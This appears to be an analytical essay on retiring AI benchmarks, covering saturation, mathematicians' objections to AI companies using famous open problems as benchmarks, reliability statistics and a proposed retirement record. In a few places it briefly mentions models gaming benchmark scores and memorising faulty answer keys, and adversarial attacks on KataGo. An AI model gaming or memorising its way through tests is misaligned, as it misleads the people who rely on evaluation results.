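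Sponsors get the most publicity when they win. After beating Kasparov, IBM had little to gain from another match and a good deal to lose. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes a similar competition in mathematics, where companies are now racing to solve the most famous open problems to show what their models can do. Publicity would explain why sponsors leave after winning, but the evidence is circumstantial, because no sponsor has said that it stopped for this reason.

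Computing costs are a plausible reason for stopping work on StarCraft II and Dota 2, but they explain much less about mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in its October 2026 release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, excluding training. For language models, designing a test may be harder than raising scores on it. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create meaningful benchmarks.

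Evidence about staff comes mostly from individual projects, such as the AlphaGo team's move to other problems and the Alberta researchers' move from checkers to poker. Success elsewhere can also remove a reason for a group's work. Timothy Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that studies how people prove theorems in order to get computers to do it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) says that one of the group's main motives disappeared once language models could prove interesting theorems without that understanding. He still thinks the question is worth studying, but his group now has to justify the work differently.

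### A few datasets and many unused ones

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examines which datasets machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Researchers working on the same kind of task came to rely on fewer datasets, and they often used datasets built for other tasks. By June 2021, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of recorded uses.

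Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. A large fraction quickly approached saturation, and many others never came into wide use. The two studies are compatible, because a field with plenty of benchmarks is still highly concentrated if five out of a hundred attract most of the papers. A few institutions can then redirect a great deal of research by dropping one popular test, while dozens of other tests fall out of use without anybody declaring them finished.

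Ott and colleagues also found that scores tend to rise in unforeseen bursts, so a period of flat scores is weak evidence that a benchmark has nothing left to measure. Progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have stalled when OpenAI dropped it, but the best score rose by 13 points in the next two months.

Concentration matters more when a benchmark has an ambitious name. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares such tests to a museum, from a children's book, that supposedly contains everything in the world. Researchers treated GLUE and the image collection ImageNet as measures of general ability, although any dataset is a finite selection made for a particular purpose. Readers who take the name literally may conclude from a full score on GLUE that language understanding is finished.

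Later studies have been narrower. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation much more carefully than Ott's team, but their sample of 60 well-known benchmarks is a poor guide to the thousands that few people use. *LAND* (2026) examines datasets for neuromorphic computing, which uses sensors and chips modelled on the nervous system. Researchers in that field cite about 14 datasets for every new one released. The ratio suggests healthy reuse but may overstate it, because some of the cited papers introduce a dataset only as a by-product, and people may be citing them for other reasons. None of these teams asked researchers why they stopped using a dataset, so the studies document the pattern better than its causes.

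### Hardt on what benchmarks are for

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). To benchmark models, researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let everyone use the training set however they like, and rank the resulting models on the test set.

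According to Hardt's summary, critics of benchmarks object that fixed tests narrow the aims of research, that competition encourages people to game the score, and that models come to exploit accidents in the data. They say the results therefore give a distorted picture of ability, especially in comparisons with humans, and often fail to carry over to the real world. Hardt accepts that benchmarks have flaws and asks why they led to progress anyway. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models rather than the evaluation of any one model.

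One result from Hardt's group shows how different these two goals are. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that when labelers are unreliable, the best policy for benchmarking is to collect one label per test question instead of several.

Suppose a team can pay for 3,000 labels on yes-or-no questions, and each label has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The team wants to compare two models whose true accuracies are 90 and 85 percent. It could label 3,000 questions once each, or 1,000 questions three times each and take the majority answer, which would be wrong 10.4 percent of the time.

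| | 3,000 questions, one label | 1,000 questions, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Better model's measured score | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Weaker model's measured score | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Measured lead | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Lead divided by its standard error | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The single labels give stronger evidence about which model is better, because the extra questions more than make up for the extra errors. But they make a model that is right 90 percent of the time appear to be right only 74 percent of the time. A benchmark can therefore rank models well and still be a poor guide to whether any of them has mastered the task.

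This argument is a partial defence of faulty benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, because wrong answers in the key do limited harm to a ranking if they affect all models alike. It fails when one model has memorised the faulty answers and another hasn't, and OpenAI's audit gave some reason to worry about that.

Researchers also can't rely on making a benchmark harder whenever models improve. In a dynamic benchmark, people collect new questions that current models get wrong, train new models on them, and repeat. Hardt's group proved that progress under this procedure can stall after a few rounds, though not that it always will.

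### The case for moving on

Researchers have limited time, and a saturated benchmark uses it badly. It can also mislead people who read meaning into tiny differences between scores.

Methods and people from a finished domain can also be useful elsewhere. Game programmers' search techniques helped to prove the values of checkers and Othello. When DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, Demis Hassabis said that the team would turn to scientific problems. In 2024 he shared a Nobel Prize with John Jumper for predicting the structures of proteins, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research. The prize is good evidence that protein prediction was a better use of DeepMind's time than more Go matches, but weaker evidence that its Go methods carried over, because a program can't learn to predict protein structures by playing against itself.

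These are reasons to move most of the effort to a new domain, but they don't explain why the old system has to become unavailable. DeepMind could have worked on proteins and still let outsiders play against AlphaGo.

### Mathematics as a benchmark

Mathematicians have objected publicly to how AI companies measure success in their field. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a new internal model. Less than two weeks later, the company announced that the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems.

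On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but argue that using those problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving them "is only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

The argument is that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of better understanding. A mathematician who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea, which others then discussed, simplified and connected to earlier work until a student could learn it from a textbook. If a model can produce a proof that nobody yet understands, a solution is no longer a reliable sign of understanding. The signatories add that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier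 work, and that AI's ideas will never become fully part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them.

Mathematicians had raised related concerns before the Navier–Stokes result. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June. The same month, Harris warned in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that company publicity was distorting public understanding of what mathematics is for. Critics made a similar complaint about computer chess, which Ensmenger thought had taught researchers little beyond how to win, but mathematicians are objecting while the work is still going on.

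### Replies from mathematicians and AI researchers

Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but didn't sign the declaration. He says some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others mainly want understanding and value solving problems as a means to it. He fears the declaration treats one of these temperaments as the right one. Gowers has contacts at OpenAI and gets early access to some of its models, but says the company has never paid him.

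Gowers's own story supports part of the declaration. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He worked out that taking differences repeatedly in this way always reduces the *n*th powers to a constant, *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He didn't prove the theorem, but the attempt helped him understand these sequences much better later. Euler had settled the case of cubes over 200 years earlier, so people can evidently learn from a problem someone else has solved. But Gowers didn't know that at the time, and a child who knows that a machine can answer at once may never try the problem.

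Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reprints a more critical response by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. Nguyen predicts that the objections "will not age well". Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen would also count it as a discovery if famous problems turned out to be easy for machines. He compares the change to satellite navigation, which lets anyone find their longitude without expertise.

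The comparison works for people who only need the answer, such as a sailor who wants to know where the ship is. The classification is a less convincing precedent because the people who wrote each part could explain it. With an AI-generated proof, there may at first be nobody who understands any of it.

In the same collection, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but blames mathematicians as well as companies. Universities and journals have long rewarded researchers for the number of results they publish. Doğan thinks it would be strange to build institutions around output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't rebut the charge that faster output could make the problem worse.

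### OpenAI's October release

AGMAI, an advisory group on mathematics and AI, asked mathematicians how companies should publish AI-generated mathematics and received over 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If companies continue, the group wants them to publish the prompts, time and cost for each result, and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. It also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding the results but let mathematicians direct that work.

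A week later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they form 372 families of results and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of those problems, the published results cover about 9 percent of the attempts. Even this model was therefore far from a full score on the problems OpenAI gave it, although some of them were harder than anything in an ordinary benchmark. Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said one proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal" (*'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, The Straits Times, 2026).

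OpenAI followed some of the group's advice. It published the number of attempts, an estimate of the computing power used, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. It promised to pay for workshops and conferences. It rejected the request to stop, saying it needs to test internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists, and that it is working to release this model.

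That is a legitimate reason for testing, but testing doesn't require announcing hundreds of results before other people can use the model. For now, anyone can check a Lean proof, but outsiders can't find out how often the model would succeed on problems they choose. They couldn't find this out about AlphaGo either, though they have better evidence about the new model's individual results.

The Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians founded in September, objected more strongly. AHM (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and rejected OpenAI's claim that it advances the subject. That goes too far if it means correct proofs of open problems have no mathematical value. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) is more balanced, calling the Navier–Stokes solution a milestone while raising questions about credit and access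 to research tools.

### Who has standing to decide

Only developers can decide to stop their own work, and they know their systems best. But stopping just means that the project is over. To show that a system has mastered the activity, developers need evidence that people outside the project can examine, especially when the claim helps sell the system.

Practitioners are better placed to judge whether a test captures what matters in the activity. Tournament checkers players knew that a proof from the standard opening left out most of the openings they use. StarCraft players noticed AlphaStar's bursts of speed before DeepMind acknowledged them. Mathematicians know that a proof is only part of what they want. But practitioners also have careers and reputations to protect, and they don't always agree, as Gowers's refusal to sign shows. Their judgment counts for more on what the activity is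 for than on whether a particular system can do it.

People who rely on the result have another standard, which is whether it serves their purpose. An engineer who only needs a theorem to be true can use a computer-checked proof that nobody understands, but that proof won't help a student who wants to know why the theorem is true. A company that uses a coding model needs to know how often it will break working software, and it can't learn that from a developer's record score or a programmer's opinion of the benchmark. These users are harmed when a verdict is wrong, so they have a strong claim to decide what is good enough. But they often depend on others for the evidence, as the Canadian funding agency did when it turned down research on checkers.

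## What to establish and keep before retiring a benchmark

People who rely on a benchmark often learn that it has been retired only when developers stop reporting scores on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Indian models do best on these two tests, so nobody can compare their best results with those of the leading models. The tests may be saturated, but developers also leave out scores to save money or to make a model look better.

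### Four separate decisions

To "retire" a benchmark can mean to stop ranking models by it, to stop running it, to stop basing any claims on it, or to declare the ability it tests achieved. Each requires different evidence.

Showing that the best models' scores on a benchmark differ by no more than the margin of error is enough reason to stop ranking those models by it. The saturation index is one attempt to measure this. The benchmark may still have other uses, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests using such a test as a coarse filter. Suppose the leading models all score about 98 percent on 500 questions, and a developer's next model scores 95. The standard error of that 3-point drop is about 1.2 points, so the new model has probably got worse at something.

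Researchers need a reason beyond saturation to stop running a benchmark altogether, such as a newer test that would catch a drop in the same capability, or a cost too high for what they learn from the runs.

Researchers can also withdraw a claim based on a test but keep the test. The SimpleBench team used to say that ordinary people beat every model it had tested on its set of over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions. It has crossed out that sentence on its website but still publishes the test. People averaged 83.7 percent and the best model, Claude Fable, scored 81.9 percent, but this lead was weak evidence for the claim because only nine people took the test. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, their average would have a standard error of 3.3 points, nearly twice the lead. Withdrawing a claim requires either a fault in the test or a result that contradicts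 the claim.

Saying that the ability has been achieved requires the most evidence. The questions have to be sound and cover the whole task, and the system has to answer them correctly and reliably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that more capable systems are not automatically more reliable, so evaluators have to measure reliability separately.

### How many trials a reliability claim takes

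If a model fails a fraction p of the time, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a perfect record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.6 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. That many trials is affordable for short questions. But GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attempts on the Zero Energy cyber range had a median cost of $168, and at that price 30,000 attempts would cost about $5 million.

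The trials also have to be independent, and repeating the same questions doesn't achieve that. Suppose a team asks a model 300 questions, 100 times each, and every answer is right. The 30,000 successes cover only 300 different questions, so by the rule of three, the model could still fail every time on as many as 1 percent of the questions it has not been asked.

Rewording a question is a better test of a model's consistency than repeating it. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times each. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. On one benchmark, answers from Alibaba's small Qwen-3 8B model disagreed 6.6 percent of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2 percent of the time when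 it changed. An earlier study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), found that models gave more than one answer to between 15 and 30 percent of questions when the wording changed. Those models were older or smaller than today's best, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

A model can also do well on single questions but often fail at least one in a series. If it is right 97 percent of the time, it passes all ten of ten independent variants of a task only 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰). To pass all ten 95 percent of the time, it would have to be right on 99.5 percent of them. Models' mistakes tend to cluster, as they did on Humanity's First Exam, so the true pass rate for ten variants may be higher than 74 percent and has to be measured.

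These limits don't cover inputs that an opponent chooses. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 63 percent chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search can find one much faster, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

### The published guidance

*BetterBench* divides a benchmark's life into five stages, the last of which is retirement. Its 46 criteria cover only the first four, because its reviewers were assessing benchmarks still in use. For retirement, it asks only that developers who stop maintaining a benchmark announce this wherever they published it.

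Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to include enough questions to separate the models, refresh the questions periodically, and publish margins of error. They also want makers to decide, when they design the test, what will lead them to revise, expand or retire it. This last recommendation deserves more attention, because sponsors who set the rule after seeing the scores can retire the test when it best suits them.

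Benchmark makers often skip basic checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same article agreed only moderately.

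Well-known benchmarks do somewhat better on statistics. Of the 24 in *BetterBench*, 10 repeated their runs or reported uncertainty. But 17 provided no easy way to reproduce their original results, and another 4 provided one for only some of them. Both reviews cover work from 2024 or earlier, and newer benchmarks may be better.

The most detailed advice on retirement comes from *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022), which examined six datasets that should not have been created. One was MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces that Microsoft took offline in 2019 after an investigation showed that many of the "celebrities" were private individuals who had not consented. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over", and left no explanation on the dataset's page. Within two months somebody uploaded a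 copy to a file-sharing site, and researchers went on to use the data in hundreds of papers.

Luccioni and colleagues propose that every withdrawn dataset should have a public report with six parts: the reasons, a plan for limiting the harm, a way to appeal, a timeline, rules for later access, and a check by conferences that new papers don't use the data. They also propose a permanent identifier for each dataset and a central list of withdrawn ones. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), withdrawn datasets still appear in peer-reviewed papers, and data-hosting sites are well placed to keep such reports.

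*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to benchmarks. It lists seven grounds for withdrawal, including saturation, contamination, wrong answers and tasks that no longer matter. It allows for partial withdrawal, in which the makers drop or repair only the faulty tasks. If the makers refuse to withdraw a benchmark or have disappeared, a government agency or industry group can withdraw it instead.

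However, their main definition of deprecation is too broad. Under it, people should avoid using the benchmark on current and future models, except for authorised purposes such as research. That is right for a test that rejects correct answers, but it would also rule out using a sound but saturated test as a quick check for a drop from 98 to 95 percent.

They also wrote a sample report, dated May 2025, that described real faults in the original SWE-bench and announced its fictional withdrawal. The report directed users to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI dropped nine months later.

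### A retirement record

A record of one or two pages could preserve most of what later researchers need. It would have seven entries.

- The claim that the results support, with the system, the kind of task, the failure rate and the level of confidence. Without this, people remember only that a machine "solved" checkers or reached a human score on "language understanding".
- The known defective items, by number. Anyone can then rescore old results without them. San Joaquin and colleagues include guidance on reading past results for the same reason.
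- The conditions that nobody varied, such as the wording, the language, the tools or the grader. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that rankings of AI agents, and decisions about whether to deploy them, change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its authors choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle large ones.
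- The search for the worst case: who searched, for how long, with what access, and what they found. "None" is an acceptable entry and a useful one, since it stops readers from mistaking an absence of known attacks for a defence.
- Access to the tasks, the grading code, each model's individual answers and the models themselves. Models can disappear sooner than tests. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose the questions for Humanity's First Exam, but by the time they ran the final evaluation, Google had withdrawn it and was sending requests to a newer model. They had to leave it out.
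- A replacement, with scores for the same models on both tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks measure the same ability, their scores should to some degree agree. Agreement isn't proof that the new test is sound, because both may share a fault. Comparing scores might not have exposed the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which somebody still had to audit.
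- A trigger for reopening the question, with a date and the name of whoever is responsible. Without one, a mistaken verdict can stand for decades, as it did for checkers.

Suppose a benchmark called Timetable has 400 questions about typed railway timetables, such as which train is the last to reach a given town before six o'clock. Its makers want to retire it because the five best models all score near the top. They might fill in the record like this.

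| Entry | Timetable |
|---|---|
| Claim supported | On typed English timetables without footnotes, the best model answered all 394 sound questions correctly. With 95% confidence, it fails on fewer than 0.8% of similar questions. |
| Defective items | 6 of 400, because two trains fit equally well. Question numbers attached. |
| Conditions never varied | One wording per question, one try, 24-hour clock, no photographs |
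| Worst-case search | Two people spent three days on it. The best model failed on 9 of 60 timetables with footnotes such as "not on public holidays". |
| Access | 300 questions public, 100 held by a university library. All answers stored. Two of the five models can be downloaded. |
| Replacement | Timetable 2, with photographs and footnotes. The five models score 71–88%. Eight weaker models come in nearly the same order on both tests. |
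| Reopen if | A new model scores below 97% on the sound questions, users report failures on ordinary timetables, or a year passes |

The record supports a different answer to each of the four decisions. The makers should stop using Timetable to rank the five best models, which answered between 391 and 394 of the sound questions correctly. If two equally good models disagreed on only three questions, one or the other would get all three right a quarter of the time. The makers should keep running the test on new models, since it costs little to run and could catch a decline. They can keep the narrow claim in the first row, but should drop any statement that models "can read timetables". They can't call the ability achieved, because real timetables have footnotes. The 9 failures in 60 show that the problem is easy to find, but they don't measure how often the model would fail at a real station,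 because the testers were looking for failures.

### Old tests and refreshed tests

Software developers routinely rerun old tests after a change to catch regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. One of SWE-bench's two sets of hidden tests checks each repair for regressions, and the researchers who defended KataGo tested new versions against earlier adversaries for the same reason.

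An old test can also become a test of reliability. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised fifteen existing benchmarks into "platinum" versions, which a model passes only if it scores 100 percent. The mathematics tests range from single operations to high school problems, so they can show the difficulty at which a model starts to make mistakes. The platinum versions have only 100 to 274 questions each. By the rule of three, a model with a perfect score could still fail on up to 3 percent of similar questions for the shortest test and 1.1 percent for the longest.

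Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench and ExploitBench, replace their questions. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private, so that outsiders can see what the exam is like but can't train on most of it.

Replacing a benchmark's questions makes progress harder to measure. Suppose last year's model scored 90 percent on the old questions and this year's scores 84 percent on the new ones. The lower score could mean that the new model is worse or that the new questions are harder. If last year's model scores 76 percent on the new questions, the new model is 8 points better on them. This comparison is possible only while someone can still run last year's model, so the best time to make it is before retiring the old test.

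### Costs and objections

This work brings little credit. Luccioni and colleagues point out that research teams change and grants end, and they think it can be better to withdraw a dataset carefully than to maintain it badly. But keeping a record of a benchmark doesn't commit anyone to maintaining it permanently. Storing the tasks, code and answers takes little work compared with writing a new benchmark, and the team can do it while its members still remember how everything works. Keeping a complex test environment running takes more work, so it may be reasonable to preserve the files and accept that a later team will have to rebuild the rest.

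Questions kept private may still leak. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, whoever tests it has to send the questions there. Benchmark makers can limit the damage by releasing a few hidden questions at a time and never reusing them to support an important claim. A leaked test is still partly useful as a regression check. Memorised answers make a high score uninformative, but if a model has seen the questions and its score still falls, something has probably gone wrong.

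San Joaquin and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to give up a benchmark on which their models look good, and that benchmark makers want to protect their earlier work. A company can also gain by discrediting a test on which a rival is ahead. The researchers propose letting outside bodies withdraw a benchmark, subject to an appeal and review by independent experts. This seems worth the delay for a benchmark that affects safety decisions or public spending. For most others, publishing the record and letting people dispute it would be enough.

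The most serious objection is that people could treat a completed record as a safety certificate. A company might write "worst-case search: two people, three days" and later cite the record as proof that its system is safe. *BetterBench* acknowledges a similar weakness in its own scoring. It weights every criterion equally, so a benchmark maker could collect points on the easy ones. A retirement record should therefore have no total score. The risk is greatest for danger tests, where readers badly want reassurance. For these tests, the worst-case entry matters more than the other six combined. If the search was short, or the searchers couldn't use the model without its safeguards, even a complete record can't support a claim that the model is safe.
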